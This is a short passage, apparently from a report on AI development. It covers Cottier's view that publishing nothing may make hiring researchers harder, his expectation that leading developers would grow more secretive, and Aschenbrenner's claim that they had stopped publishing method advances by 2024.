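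Cottier suggests that a company that publishes nothing may find it harder to hire researchers, because they prefer to work where they can show others what they have done. Cottier still expected the leading developers to become more secretive each year. According to Aschenbrenner, they had stopped publishing their advances in methods by 2024.
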